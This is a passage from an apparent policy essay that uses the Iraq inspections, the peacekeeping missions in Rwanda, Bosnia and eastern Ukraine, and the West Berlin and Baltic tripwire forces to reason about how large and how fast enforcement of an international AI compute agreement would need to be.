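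These costs limit how long an army can wait, even if inspections have no deadline. The Carnegie paper opposed a time limit on inspections because it would reward Iraq for stalling. But a government with 200,000 soldiers waiting in the desert must soon either use them or bring some home, which weakens the threat that got the inspectors in. Blix asked for months and got 11 days, which shows how poorly the inspection and military timetables matched. This doesn't prove that the cost of waiting caused the war, since the Bush administration may have decided on it regardless of what inspectors found.

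A compute agreement could last for decades, and it would need its threat the whole time. Any halting capacity therefore has to be cheap to keep ready. A power switch under joint control or aircraft at their usual bases would be cheap enough, but an army on a border would not.

### Why finding nothing did not prevent the war

Perle's objection was logically sound, although the weapons he was worried about did not exist. How much a clean inspection should reassure a government depends on how likely the inspectors were to find something if it was there. Let p be the probability a government gives to hidden weapons before the inspections, and d the chance that inspectors would have found them by now. If they have found nothing, the probability should fall to

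p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

A government that begins 90% sure Iraq has banned weapons, and thinks inspectors have a 50% chance of finding them, should still be 82% sure after the inspectors find nothing. If it thinks they have only a 10% chance, as someone with Perle's view of Iraqi concealment might, it should be 89% sure, almost as sure as it was before hundreds of inspections. If it thinks they have a 90% chance, its confidence should drop to 47%. These figures are illustrations, but they show why two governments could read the same clean reports and disagree about war.

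Parties to a compute agreement could try to agree on d before a crisis. For example, one team could set up a disguised test site and another could search for it, and both sides would then know roughly how strong the evidence is when a search finds nothing. A state with something to hide would probably hide it better than the test team, so the result would be an upper limit on d.

Iraq made its position worse in 1991 by secretly destroying many weapons without inspectors present. Twelve years later it was digging up fragments to prove it. Excavations accounted for 128 of the 157 biological bombs it claimed to have destroyed. In June 2003 Blix was still warning that it was "not justified" to conclude that something existed because it was unaccounted for, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq's weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003). Similarly, if a company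 scraps 50,000 AI chips without a witness, other governments may suspect for years that the chips are in a hidden cluster.

### A defeated country is a weak guide

Iraq accepted inspections as a condition of a cease-fire after losing a war. It was under sanctions, and foreign aircraft already patrolled most of its airspace. It had no nuclear weapons and no right to inspect the countries that inspected it. Even so, it kept inspectors out for almost four years.

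The United States and China would have to agree to inspections, and each would want to inspect the other. Each has a veto in the Security Council, so neither would face a resolution like 687. Neither could credibly threaten to invade the other, or to ground the other's air force for a day while inspectors visited a data center. Both would have to accept any halting capacity in advance, as part of the agreement.

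Iraq is more relevant to a smaller state that hosts a hidden cluster. The United States and China might jointly threaten such a state with force, and it would have little protection if they did. But the invasion of 2003 gave such states a reason to doubt that accepting inspections would prevent an attack, because Iraq had let the inspectors in and was destroying its missiles when the war began.

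## Forces too small for their orders: Rwanda, Bosnia and eastern Ukraine

The Security Council never sent Boyd's 30,000 troops to Iraq, so nobody knows whether they would have been enough. It did send soldiers to Rwanda and Bosnia, where armed groups committed mass murder near them. Eastern Ukraine got only unarmed monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a body of 57 states that decides by consensus.

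| Mission | Largest number proposed | Authorised | Present when it mattered | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda, April 1994 | 4,500 | 2,548 | about 2,500, badly equipped | Do not fire unless fired upon |
| Bosnian safe areas, July 1995 | 34,000 extra | 7,600 extra | about 600 at Srebrenica, half of them infantry | Deter attacks, using force in self-defence |
| Eastern Ukraine, February 2022 | 20,000 soldiers | 1,000 monitors | about 700 monitors | Observe and report |

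### Rwanda: cut to what governments would accept

In August 1993 Rwanda's government, dominated by the Hutu majority, signed a peace agreement with the Rwandan Patriotic Front (RPF), a mainly Tutsi rebel army. The agreement gave an international force broad duties, including tracking down hidden weapons, and assumed it could arrive in about a month. Roméo Dallaire, a Canadian general, went to Rwanda to work out how large the force should be.

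According to the independent inquiry that the United Nations published in 1999, Dallaire's team thought the mission in Rwanda needed 4,500 troops. UN officials believed the Security Council would never agree to that, since the United States had suggested a symbolic 100 and France thought 1,000 would do, so the Secretary-General asked for 2,548. The Council approved the force in October 1993 but dropped the task of helping to recover weapons. Even 4,500 may have been too low. Dallaire told the inquiry he would have reconsidered the estimate if he had known of a UN report, published that August, that discussed whether killings of Tutsi might already amount to genocide.

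UNAMIR's troops in Rwanda took almost five months to arrive in full. Dallaire and Poulin (1995) write that the mission had barely a third of the minimum equipment it needed. It had asked for 22 armoured personnel carriers and received eight, five of which could be driven.

The UN force in Rwanda also had narrow orders. In January 1994 an informant in a Hutu militia told its commander, Roméo Dallaire, about a weapons store, a register of Tutsi in the capital, Kigali, and a plan to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would withdraw the rest of its troops. Dallaire told UN headquarters in New York that he intended to raid the store within 36 hours. Headquarters forbade the raid as beyond his mandate and told him to raise the matter with Rwanda's president. His draft rules of engagement allowed force against ethnic killings, but Human Rights Watch found that headquarters kept insisting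 on a narrow reading, so Dallaire repeatedly ordered his troops to negotiate.

On 6 April 1994 the president's plane was shot down, and the genocide began within hours. Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers the next day, and Belgium withdrew its contingent, as the plotters had hoped. About 2,000 people had taken refuge at a school that Belgian troops were guarding. When the troops left on 11 April, soldiers and militiamen waiting outside massacred many of the people left behind. On 21 April the UN Security Council cut the force to about 270. On 17 May it authorised 5,500 troops, but only 550 were there by 25 July. By then the Rwandan Patriotic Front had won the war and about 800,000 people were dead.

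The United Nations inquiry also faulted the Secretary-General's threat, made before the genocide, to withdraw the peacekeepers unless Rwanda's politicians made progress. The extremists wanted the peacekeepers gone, so the threat may have encouraged obstruction. Recalling inspectors as the first response to a violation of a compute agreement would repeat this mistake.

### Whether 5,000 troops could have stopped the genocide

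Dallaire believed that 5,000 troops with the right orders could have prevented most of the killing. Feil (1998), in *Preventing Genocide*, tested this claim with a panel of senior officers and largely agreed, concluding that a modern force of 5,000, mostly from one country and sent between 7 and 21 April, could have significantly changed the outcome.

Dallaire matched his options to the resistance the force might meet. If both armies fought it at full strength, which he thought very unlikely, only the United States could mount the operation. If small units blocked roads and harassed the troops, which he thought most likely, a multinational force of five battalions would be enough. Against scattered local bands, the original force would be enough with some reinforcement and firm political backing. If nobody resisted, the original force would need only slightly better weapons and transport.

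The five battalions would arrive in stages. Two would fly into Kigali and secure it, while special teams silenced the extremist radio stations. A third would drive down the east of the country from Uganda. The last two would then secure the northwest and west, and the third would move to Kigali as a reserve that could fly wherever it was needed.

Some of the officers on the panel accepted the number of troops but wanted different orders. They doubted soldiers could tell genocidal killing from ordinary civil war fighting. A force that stopped only the genocide would also seem to be helping the RPF, which was winning and might not halt its advance. They preferred to fly the whole force in together with orders to stop all violence. They also thought fewer troops might be needed if the force arrived earlier.

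The best evidence for Feil's view is how armed foreigners fared in Rwanda that year. Troops from several countries flew into Kigali within days to evacuate foreign citizens, and nobody opposed them. French troops met no serious resistance in the southwest that summer, and even Dallaire's remaining 450 peacekeepers protected thousands of people. None of these is a close test of that view, though. Evacuating foreigners did not interfere with the killing, and France had long been an ally of the Hutu government.

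Kuperman argues in *The Limits of Humanitarian Intervention* that intervention in Rwanda would have come too late for most of the victims. He estimates that a force ordered in as soon as Western leaders knew the genocide was nationwide would have saved at most a quarter of the 500,000 Tutsi who died. In a talk covered in The Dartmouth's *Rwandan intervention would not have worked* (2000), he said the intervention would have needed at least 15,000 troops, who would have taken nearly a month to deploy. Reason magazine's account of the book adds that the perpetrators might have killed faster once they saw troops on the way.

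What an intervention in Rwanda could have achieved depends heavily on when American officials knew enough to act. Kuperman argued that President Clinton could not have known of an attempted genocide until about 20 April. Des Forges (2000), in *Shame; Rationalizing Western Apathy on Rwanda*, replied that American officials knew within two days that extremists with a genocidal agenda had murdered Rwanda's legitimate leaders.

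The pace of the killing matters just as much. Suppose half of the victims died in the first 15 days, and half of those remaining in each 15 days after that. The share still alive on day t would be

2^(−t/15)

If it takes two weeks to recognise the Rwandan genocide and 30 days to deploy, the force is complete on day 44, when 13% of the eventual victims are still alive. Recognising it on day 2 raises that share to 23%. If the killing had instead gone on at an even pace for 100 days, 56% would still have been alive on day 44. The true pace is uncertain. At the end of April the UN estimated that 200,000 people were dead, a quarter of the eventual total, but officials were counting in the middle of a war.

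Feil and Kuperman disagree less than they seem to, because Feil is mainly concerned with what 5,000 troops could have done if they had arrived in the first two weeks, and Kuperman with whether they could have arrived by then. Kuperman's objection also doesn't apply to troops already in the country. Dallaire had 2,500 there on 6 April, and the United Nations inquiry concluded that a force of that size should have been able to stop or at least limit the massacres. This may be too optimistic, since Dallaire and Poulin point out that their 2,500 troops were poorly trained and were among some 60,000 government and rebel soldiers. But the troops could have received better equipment and different orders in the months before the genocide, when warnings were already coming in.

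Delay does less harm in one way when the violation is a training run. In Rwanda, each day of delay led to thousands more deaths. Inspectors who stop a 29-day training run on day 28 prevent nearly all of the harm, provided they also secure the partly trained model, though they may prevent none of it if they arrive on day 30.

### Bosnia: 34,000 troops or the light option

During the Bosnian war, Bosnian Serb forces besieged several towns full of Muslim civilians. In 1993 the Security Council declared Srebrenica and five other towns "safe areas" and told the UN force in Bosnia to deter attacks on them. The Council avoided the words "protect" and "defend" in that order.

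According to the United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999), a report by Secretary-General Kofi Annan, officials first offered the Council several options. A token presence would take 110 to 2,200 people, a force able to "protect" the areas 4,500 to 12,500, and one able to "defend" them 15,000. Nobody explained the difference between protecting and defending. Two weeks later the force's commander estimated that deterrence through strength would take about 34,000 additional troops. The Secretary-General at the time mentioned this figure but also offered a "light option" of 7,600, which would rely on the threat of air attack. The Council chose the light option. None of the resolution's sponsors initially offered any extra troops, though France and Britain later sent some.

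By mid-1995 the UN force in Bosnia had grown to more than 30,000 troops, but they had many other tasks, including escorting aid convoys. Srebrenica had about 600 Dutch soldiers, of whom roughly 300 were infantry. At first they watched a 50-kilometre boundary from eight observation posts, about one every six kilometres. Each post had about seven soldiers and was meant for observing, not fighting.

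The besiegers also controlled who and what went in. They cut off the battalion's fuel in February 1995, so the Dutch patrolled on foot. They kept soldiers on leave from returning, which reduced the battalion by about 150 people. When the Serbs attacked in July, 150 "fighting men" faced 2,000 Serbs with tanks and artillery, by Annan's count.

So the town's defence depended on NATO aircraft, and the procedure for using them was slow because both NATO and the UN had to approve each strike, an arrangement known as the "dual key". The Serbs attacked on 6 July. The Dutch commander asked for air support that day and several times afterwards, but some of his superiors discouraged the requests and others may never have received them. NATO finally bombed on 11 July, the day the town fell. Serb forces then executed thousands of men and boys.

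Annan gave four reasons for the UN's reluctance to use air power. Officials feared that air strikes would draw the UN into the war, that they would lose control of events, that aid deliveries would stop, and that the Serbs would retaliate against the peacekeepers whom air power was supposed to support. The last fear was well founded, because the Serbs had taken hundreds of peacekeepers hostage after air strikes that May.

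More warning might not have saved Srebrenica. UN officials did not know in advance about the attack there, but the Serbs publicly announced their attack on Žepa, another safe area, and still took it. Threats had worked earlier when the Serbs believed them. They pulled back from key positions above Sarajevo in August 1993 and withdrew many of their heavy weapons in February 1994, both times partly because they feared air strikes.

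In late August 1995 NATO began a much larger bombing campaign. It helped to end the war, although Croatian and Bosnian ground offensives also contributed a great deal. By then the UN had fewer soldiers in exposed places, and Annan calls it a "tragic irony" that the loss of Srebrenica had made it harder to take them hostage.

### Eastern Ukraine: hundreds of thousands of violations, and no response

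In March 2014, after Russia occupied Crimea, the OSCE agreed to send 100 civilian monitors to Ukraine, with room for 400 more. Fighting then broke out in the east between Ukrainian forces and separatists whom Russia armed and supported. In 2015 the OSCE raised the ceiling to 1,000 monitors. By early 2022 the mission had about 700 international monitors, along with drones and fixed cameras, to watch a front line more than 400 kilometres long.

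The OSCE's monitors in eastern Ukraine could record almost any shot they heard or saw. Counting each explosion and each burst of fire as a ceasefire violation, they recorded about 400,000 violations in 2017, or 1,100 a day, and about 94,000 in 2021. Most of the decline came after an agreement on stricter ceasefire rules in July 2020, while the size of the mission hardly changed.

The OSCE mission in eastern Ukraine had no power to punish or prevent violations. A joint centre of Ukrainian and Russian officers was supposed to follow up on incidents, but Russia withdrew its officers in December 2017. Armed groups regularly turned patrols back and jammed or shot at drones. In 2014 separatists held eight monitors captive for about a month. A separate OSCE team of around 20 observers watched two crossing points on the Russian border, about 400 kilometres of which Ukraine had lost control of. No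 rule required traffic to use those two points, unlike at Votkinsk, where the INF Treaty had required large cargo to pass through one gate.

Ukraine asked for UN peacekeepers in the east of the country in 2015. In 2017 Russia proposed a lightly armed UN force to protect the OSCE monitors, which would have done little to protect anyone else. In 2018 Richard Gowan, a specialist on peacekeeping, proposed about 20,000 soldiers and 4,000 police for the whole region. Ukraine and Russia never agreed on what a UN force would do.

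Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and the OSCE evacuated its monitoring mission's international staff. Russia then refused to extend the mission's mandate, which expired at the end of March.

Nobody had asked the mission to enforce anything, so it would be unfair to call it a failed attempt at enforcement. It arranged local truces so that engineers could repair water and power lines, and its reports made it harder for either side to lie about the fighting.

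### Planning for the bad case: the Brahimi report

After Rwanda and Srebrenica, Annan asked a panel led by Lakhdar Brahimi, a former Algerian foreign minister, to review UN peacekeeping. The panel reported in August 2000, and three of its recommendations concern the size of a force and when it deploys.

Planners must not assume the best of local leaders who have behaved very badly in the past. UN officials should tell the Security Council what it needs to know, even when it doesn't want to hear it. In Rwanda, that would have meant asking for 4,500 troops and leaving it to the Council to refuse.

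Panda's advice against worst-case planning applies to the earlier decision about whether to sign an agreement. Once a government has signed and sent people into danger, it should make them strong enough to handle the trouble it has good reason to expect.

The panel also wanted the Council to keep the resolution for any large mission in draft until governments had firmly committed the troops. In Rwanda, where the Council authorised 5,500 troops in May 1994, this rule would have exposed the lack of commitments but might not have produced any more soldiers. It would also let a government quietly block a mission by withholding its troops. The rule suits a compute agreement better, because the parties could delay the start of the limits until inspectors and equipment were ready, although training would remain unrestricted in the meantime.

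Lastly, the panel said the UN should be able to deploy a traditional peacekeeping mission within 30 days of a resolution and a complex one within 90. The panel considered the first six to twelve weeks after a ceasefire the most critical for a mission's credibility. The UN has often missed these deadlines, and even a mission that met them would arrive too late to stop a month-long training run. An inspectorate can therefore phase in some of its later work, but it has to recruit the people who would stop a violation before one occurs.

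### What the statistics find about force size

Rwanda and Srebrenica are famous because they went so badly, so they are a poor guide to what peacekeepers usually achieve. *United Nations Peacekeeping and Civilian Protection in Civil War*, a 2013 paper by Lisa Hultman, Jacob Kathman and Megan Shannon, looks for an average effect by comparing the monthly number of UN personnel in African civil wars from 1991 to 2008 with the number of civilians whom armed groups deliberately killed. Its model predicts about 106 killings a month in a typical conflict with no UN troops, and fewer than two with 8,000 troops. Killings also tended to be lower with more UN police, but higher with more unarmed observers.

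The 2014 article *Beyond Keeping Peace* examined battle deaths in African civil wars from 1992 to 2011. An increase from no peacekeeping troops to 10,000 was associated with a fall of more than 70% in these deaths. Police and observers made no clear difference.

These results are averages over many conflicts, so they are a poor guide to the size of force needed in an extreme case, which is what an agreement on dangerous AI would exist to prevent. If each extra thousand troops has the same proportional effect, a drop from 106 killings a month to 2 over 8,000 troops means that each thousand cuts killings by about 39%. A force of 2,500 should then leave about 31 killings a month. Rwanda had 2,500 peacekeepers in April 1994, and the UN estimated that 200,000 people died that month.

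In *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations* (2019), Håvard Hegre, Hultman and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård estimated how peacekeeping affects the chance that a conflict starts, escalates, continues or returns, then simulated 2001 to 2013 under different UN policies. In their most ambitious scenario, the UN spends $200 billion over those years on missions with strong mandates. Major armed conflict falls by up to two-thirds compared with a world without peacekeeping, and 150,000 fewer people die, at a cost of about $1.3 million per life saved. These results depend on the accuracy of the underlying estimates, and no UN budget has come near the spending in this scenario.

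Military planners often use the simpler rule that pacifying a population takes 20 soldiers for every 1,000 inhabitants. Jeffrey Friedman tested it in *Manpower and Counterinsurgency* (2011) on 171 campaigns against insurgents since the First World War. Campaigns with more troops per inhabitant tended to be more successful, but Friedman found no support for 20 per 1,000, or any other number, as a reliable threshold. For Rwanda, which had about seven million people, the rule would have required 140,000 troops, 28 times what Feil and Dallaire thought necessary.

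### Why the numbers may mislead

All of these studies have to deal with selection effects, because governments don't send peacekeepers to conflicts at random. For example, suppose mild conflicts have 20 killings a month each and severe ones have 200. If peacekeepers halve the killing wherever they go, but the UN sends them only to the severe conflicts, an observer would find 100 killings a month in each conflict with peacekeepers and 20 in each conflict without them, and might conclude that peacekeepers make things worse.

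The bias can also run the other way if governments send large forces only when the fighters are already tired of the war, because the violence would then have fallen without them. Virginia Page Fortna's 2008 book *Does Peacekeeping Work?* found that peacekeepers tend to go to the harder cases, which suggests that simple comparisons understate their value. Hultman and colleagues allowed for several differences between conflicts, but nobody can measure everything that governments consider before they risk their soldiers. The result for observers may also be a selection effect, since the UN may send them where violence is rising and no government will risk troops.

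Even if larger missions save lives, their firepower may not be the reason. Lise Howard argues in *Power in Peacekeeping* (2019) that UN peacekeepers rarely fight and are not good at it. She argues that they work mostly by persuasion, such as mediating and explaining an agreement to the public, and by inducement, such as aid, jobs and money for those who cooperate. A mission with 8,000 soldiers also brings more money and diplomatic attention than one with 800, and these may explain part of the link between mission size and lives saved.

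This fits much of the record in Bosnia and Ukraine, where violence fell after negotiated agreements. It fits less well with Bosnia in the summer of 1995, when years of persuasion had failed and bombing helped produce a settlement. Persuasion and inducement can work only on a party that would rather have the agreement than not, and the organisers of the Rwandan genocide wanted to destroy their peace agreement.

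### Guarding a few hundred buildings

A data center is in some ways much easier to control than a country. The killers in Rwanda needed little more than machetes and roadblocks, so stopping them would have required troops almost everywhere. A large training run stops when someone cuts the power. Ratios of troops to inhabitants are therefore no use for estimating the enforcement capacity a compute agreement needs, and the number of sites matters far more.

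Guards at data centers could also be spread too thinly. If 5,000 guards covered 300 sites, each site would have about 17. Keeping one position filled around the clock takes roughly five people, allowing for shifts, leave and illness, so only three or four would be on duty at a time. That is fewer than at a Dutch observation post in Srebrenica. They could raise an alarm, but could not hold the building against a company of the host's police. Dallaire kept one battalion in five as a mobile reserve for this reason. A reserve might work in a small country that tolerated it, but the United States and China are unlikely to let a foreign battalion fly between their data centers.

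The host government would also control inspectors' supplies and staff rotation. Bosnian Serb forces weakened the Dutch battalion for months before attacking it by holding up fuel and refusing to let soldiers return from leave. A government could weaken inspectors in the same way by delaying visas, spare parts or a data connection, and each delay might look too minor to justify a crisis. An agreement could reduce this risk by treating any gap in staffing or data longer than a fixed number of days as a violation in itself.

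The risk that inspectors become hostages may be the hardest problem to solve. If the planned response to a serious violation is to bomb the data center, having inspectors inside makes the threat less believable, and the host can weaken it further by refusing to let them leave. Remote sensors, or a power cutoff that inspectors could trigger from elsewhere, would avoid this. Keeping people on site makes sense if they are meant as a tripwire, like the Western troops in West Berlin, whose deaths would draw their governments into the conflict. But an attack may instead lead a government to withdraw, as Belgium did from Rwanda after ten of its soldiers were murdered.

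Rwanda is least useful as a guide when it comes to the size of the opponent. Feil's 5,000 troops might have intimidated light infantry and militias. No force that Washington or Beijing would admit could intimidate the American or Chinese army, so adding guards at their data centers would soon stop improving security. Howard's methods would matter more in those countries, above all the knowledge that the other side will keep to its limits only as long as the inspectors can do their work.

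## Small forces as a promise of larger ones: West Berlin and the Baltic states

During the Cold War, the Western allies kept about 12,000 soldiers, 7,000 of them American, in West Berlin, deep inside East Germany. They were far too few to fight off the Soviet army, but it never attacked, and many strategists concluded that a force too small to win could still prevent a war. If they were right, a few inspectors at each site might help protect a compute agreement in countries where no foreign force could enforce it.

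### Why a hopeless garrison might deter

The best-known form of the argument comes from *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of a 1966 book by the economist Thomas Schelling. He points out that everyone believes a country will defend its own territory, but a promise to fight for another country's is easy to doubt. Some French people doubted that American troops would defend France, though nobody doubted that they would defend California.

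The Berlin garrison was there to remove that doubt. Schelling asked what 7,000 American troops could do against the Soviet army and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." Their deaths would make it very hard for Washington not to respond. The garrison also shifted the decision about whether to start a war from the West to the Soviet Union, which would have had to kill Americans to occupy West Berlin.

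A small force works as a promise of a larger one only if an attack on it would be unmistakable, the casualties would matter politically, and the larger force could arrive in time. In West Berlin, the larger force was ultimately the American nuclear arsenal, which could be used without waiting weeks for troops to cross the Atlantic.

Schelling was especially concerned about ambiguity. A violator that can get what it wants without touching the tripwire will do so. The boundary of West Berlin was exact and Western troops stood behind it, so even a small encroachment was hard to ignore. But the Western commitment to Berlin as a whole was vague, so when East Germany built the Wall in 1961, the Western governments could and did interpret their obligations as not requiring them to knock it down. Schelling thought the Soviets had probably expected this.

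Weighing the penalty against the gain, as with the test ban, shows how much difference the troops have to make. If an attacker would lose four times as much from an effective response as it would gain without one, it should hold back once it puts the chance of such a response above 20%. A tripwire that adds six percentage points therefore prevents the attack if the chance was 16% without it, but not if it was 5%. The chance of an effective response stays low if the defender is certain to respond but will come too late.

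### Korea, Belgium and the Berlin archives

In *The Truth About Tripwires*, Reiter and Poast (2021) argue that small deployments do little to deter attacks, because soldiers' deaths do not reliably commit a government to war. They add that even if they did, an attacker might still gamble on a fait accompli, seizing the territory before help arrives and becoming so well placed that no one wants to force it out.

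Their main evidence comes from Korea. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused, partly because of the Americans. By September North Korea estimated that only 500 to 2,400 were left. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim assured him it would be over within days. Stalin wanted it to be too quick for the Americans "to come to their senses".

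The Soviet Union had also tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Communists had won the civil war in China. Reiter and Poast do not claim that the American withdrawal was enough to cause the invasion. Korea in 1950 is also a poor test of Schelling's theory, because the United States had made no clear commitment to fight. Schelling wrote that nobody could confidently have predicted in May 1950 what Washington would do. The United States did send an army, but the few hundred Americans already in South Korea had not convinced Stalin that one would arrive in time.

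Their other main case is Belgium in 1914, where Britain had stationed no troops. Germany's war plan required a rapid march through Belgium to Paris. Its army chief, Helmuth von Moltke, assumed Britain would join the war and accepted this because he expected British troops to arrive too late. The Belgian chief of staff had estimated that the fortress city of Liège needed 60,000 defenders, but it had 25,000 and fell only two days behind the German schedule.

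Reiter and Poast conclude that a large British force in Belgium could have prevented the war and that a token one could not. Nobody can test what a large force would have done, but the German generals' papers are good evidence about the token one. The generals already expected a British response and did not fear it, and a token force would only have made that response certain.

Reiter and Poast argue that the West Berlin garrison had no attack to deter, citing archives that opened after Schelling wrote. According to Soviet and East German records, neither Stalin nor Khrushchev intended to invade the city, and officials did not discuss an invasion even as a contingency. But the records would look much the same if the garrison had worked perfectly, because leaders who assume that an attack would mean war have no reason to discuss one. The records do show that Warsaw Pact officials worried in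 1961 about how the West would react when they closed the border.

Other researchers are more favourable to small forces. Slack's *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a dissertation written before Reiter and Poast's article, argues that a small force can deter even a non-nuclear war, because nationalism at home obliges the government to honour its commitment. Gartzke and Kagotani's *Being There* (2017) uses data on American allies since the Second World War. It finds that deterrence failed less often when a larger share of American forces was on an ally's territory, and more often when a larger share was nearby but outside it. This is a reason to station forces on an ally's territory rather than near it, but it doesn't show how small those forces can be.

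Reiter and Poast's remedy is also disputed. According to an article in War on the Rocks, forces able to blunt an attack would have only a marginal effect on an aggressor planning a fait accompli, because the local military balance does not decide whether that strategy works.

### Whether soldiers' deaths make people want war

Governments have often failed to escalate after losing soldiers. The United States withdrew from Beirut after losing soldiers there in 1983 and from Mogadishu after losing soldiers there in 1993, and Belgium did the same in Rwanda in 1994. In the autumn of 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, and naval recruitment fell by 15%.

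Surveys allow a more controlled test. The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward describe their survey in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018). They showed each of 1,200 people on an online work platform five pairs of invented wars in which one country attacked another. They randomly varied 15 details, including the number of American troops in the attacked country, and asked about support for American intervention. The table gives the approximate effects.

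| Change in the scenario | Change in support, percentage points |
|---|---|
| A few thousand US troops present instead of none | +3 |
| Tens of thousands of US troops present instead of none | +3 |
| An alliance treaty with the victim | +5 |
| UN Security Council approval | +5 |
| Even odds of success instead of near certainty | −6 |
| Probable failure instead of near certainty | −15 |
| Several thousand US casualties expected instead of several hundred | −8 |
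| More than 10,000 US casualties expected instead of several hundred | −17 |

A few thousand troops had about the same effect as tens of thousands, which favors a smaller, less expensive tripwire force. But the effect was small either way, and respondents cared far more about whether the war could be won and what it would cost.

In these scenarios nobody had attacked the American troops, so the survey measured the effect of their presence but not of their deaths. Musgrave and Ward (2021) tested the effect of attacks in two further experiments, reported in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments*. They found that attacks on troops stationed abroad raised support for escalation "only modestly", and that the pattern fitted a wish for revenge better than concern for the country's reputation.

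In another survey, described on Vandenbroeck's website, the polling organisation NORC asked 2,000 ordinary Americans and 700 former policymakers to imagine a Chinese attack on an American aircraft carrier. Half of them read that 250 sailors had died, and half that nobody had. Support for a counterstrike was 57% with the deaths and 51% without them, so the deaths had a real but small effect. Respondents also gave reputation as a reason more often than revenge, contrary to Musgrave and Ward's result, though people may not like to admit to wanting revenge.

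The two surveys asked about different wars, so their results can't be added directly. Still, if deaths raise support by six points and probable failure lowers it by 15, an attacker who wins quickly could reduce support for war by more than the deaths raise it. Casualties can also reduce support once a war is under way. In *Losing on the home front?*, Fetzer, Souza and colleagues (2024) studied nine countries with troops in Afghanistan and found that battlefield deaths increased public demand for withdrawal.

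Public opinion alone doesn't decide whether a country responds, and a leader who wants to respond can stir up anger over the dead. But leaders may not want to. In *Untied Hands*, Reiter (2025) argues that governments rarely follow Schelling's advice to give up the freedom to back down, because being unable to back down could lead to a catastrophic war. An opponent who knows this will expect them to look for a way out.

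### From battalions to brigades in the Baltic states

In 2016 NATO agreed to station a multinational battlegroup of about 1,200 troops in each of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. In war games that the RAND Corporation published the same year, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn and Riga, the Estonian and Latvian capitals, in about 60 hours. RAND's analysts estimated that preventing such a rapid defeat would take about seven brigades, three of them heavily armoured, with air and artillery support and in position when the fighting began. A brigade usually has 3,000 to 5,000 soldiers, so seven would have roughly six to ten times as many troops as the three Baltic battlegroups combined.

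After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO moved towards the larger figure. In June its leaders agreed to expand the battlegroups to brigades where and when necessary, and Germany later promised Lithuania a permanent brigade of about 5,000 people by 2027. Ward reports that both scholars and officials at a June 2022 meeting on the Baltic deployments doubted that a tripwire was enough. Russia has not attacked the three countries, but this does not show who was right, because it may never have planned to.

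The number of troops needed depends mostly on their task. A battalion may be enough to commit the countries that send it, while several brigades might delay an invasion until help arrives. RUSI's *Thinking Beyond the Baltics for Deterring Russia* cites estimates that containing Russian breakthroughs on NATO's eastern flank could take up to 300,000 additional troops and 1,400 tanks. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center recommends that European governments plan for reduced or delayed American help. That possibility weakens any tripwire force meant to bring the Americans in.

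Troops who serve as a signal have to be seen, but an attacker who can see them can also target them first. Clingendael (2026), a Dutch research institute, warns that NATO's forward forces now operate under constant detection and have to be able to survive it. It recommends dispersed, hard-to-spot equipment and a "limited but credible human presence".

Plans for a force to reassure Ukraine after a ceasefire raised the same question about what the troops would be for. In January 2025 President Zelensky said at least 200,000 European troops would be needed, and a month later British and French planners were discussing fewer than 30,000. Britain and France signed a declaration of intent with Ukraine in January 2026 to send troops once the fighting stopped. Fewer than 30,000 troops could not hold a front of about 1,000 kilometres, so their value would depend on how Russia expected their governments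 to respond to an attack on them.

The 60 hours in RAND's war games are close to the 69 hours that a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take on 10,000 H100-equivalents. NATO answered by moving more of the response forward before a crisis, which is hardly possible at an American or Chinese data center.

### What it means to throw the inspectors out

A handful of inspectors can be as good a tripwire as a battalion, in the sense that a host government cannot expel resident inspectors secretly. Their home government will know within hours, and probably within minutes if they report on a fixed schedule.

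North Korea twice expelled IAEA inspectors before testing a nuclear weapon, and both times the expulsion was a clear and accurate warning. It first expelled them at the end of December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty two weeks later, and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. It let inspectors return in 2007, expelled them again in April 2009, and carried out its second test the following month. Other governments had almost four years to act on the first warning, but they had not agreed in advance on what to do, and they could not stop the program.

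Expelling inspectors is weaker evidence of a violation if the host could cheat without expelling them. Suppose, with invented figures, that other governments think there is a 5% chance that a host is planning a forbidden training run, and that an innocent host would expel inspectors 2% of the time, perhaps over a spying scandal. If a guilty host would expel them half the time, an expulsion should raise suspicion from 5% to 57%. But if the inspectors can see so little that a guilty host would expel them only 10% of the time, an expulsion should raise suspicion to just 21%, and if the host lets them stay, suspicion should fall only to 4.6%. A team that just lives at the site is therefore a poor tripwire, because the host can carry out a forbidden run in the next room, much as East Germany could build the Wall without entering West Berlin.

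The tripwire therefore depends on monitoring. If inspectors have meters and records that would reveal a large training run, the host has to expel them or cut off their access to that data before it can cheat, and either step is visible. The host can still try to make the step look minor. Iran removed the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras in 2022 and barred only some of its inspectors in 2023, and neither act set off a decisive response.

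The host can also expel the inspectors without killing anyone. If Musgrave and Ward are right that the public reaction to attacks on troops is mostly a wish for revenge, an expulsion would provoke even less of a reaction. Inspectors might die if the host stormed the site, but it would have little reason to, since they are unarmed.

The other parties could act out of fear rather than revenge. Schelling's point about California was that nobody doubts a country will defend itself, and a training run that might cause a catastrophe everywhere would threaten the other parties' own populations. A government that believed this would have a strong motive to act, whether or not its inspectors were hurt. But it would have the same motive with no inspectors in the country, so their presence would add information more than commitment. Governments also disagree about how dangerous such a run would be,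 so the host might reasonably expect some to hesitate.

Timing is the tripwire's greatest weakness. A finished model is an unusually complete fait accompli, because its owner can copy it and no army can take it back. If it is as capable as the agreement's supporters fear, it would also strengthen the violator against any later response, as captured territory does in Reiter and Poast's account. The violator can also choose when to trip the wire by expelling the inspectors. If the violator expels them when they become suspicious, 90% of the way through a 69-hour run, it needs only seven more hours to finish.

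### Making the response automatic

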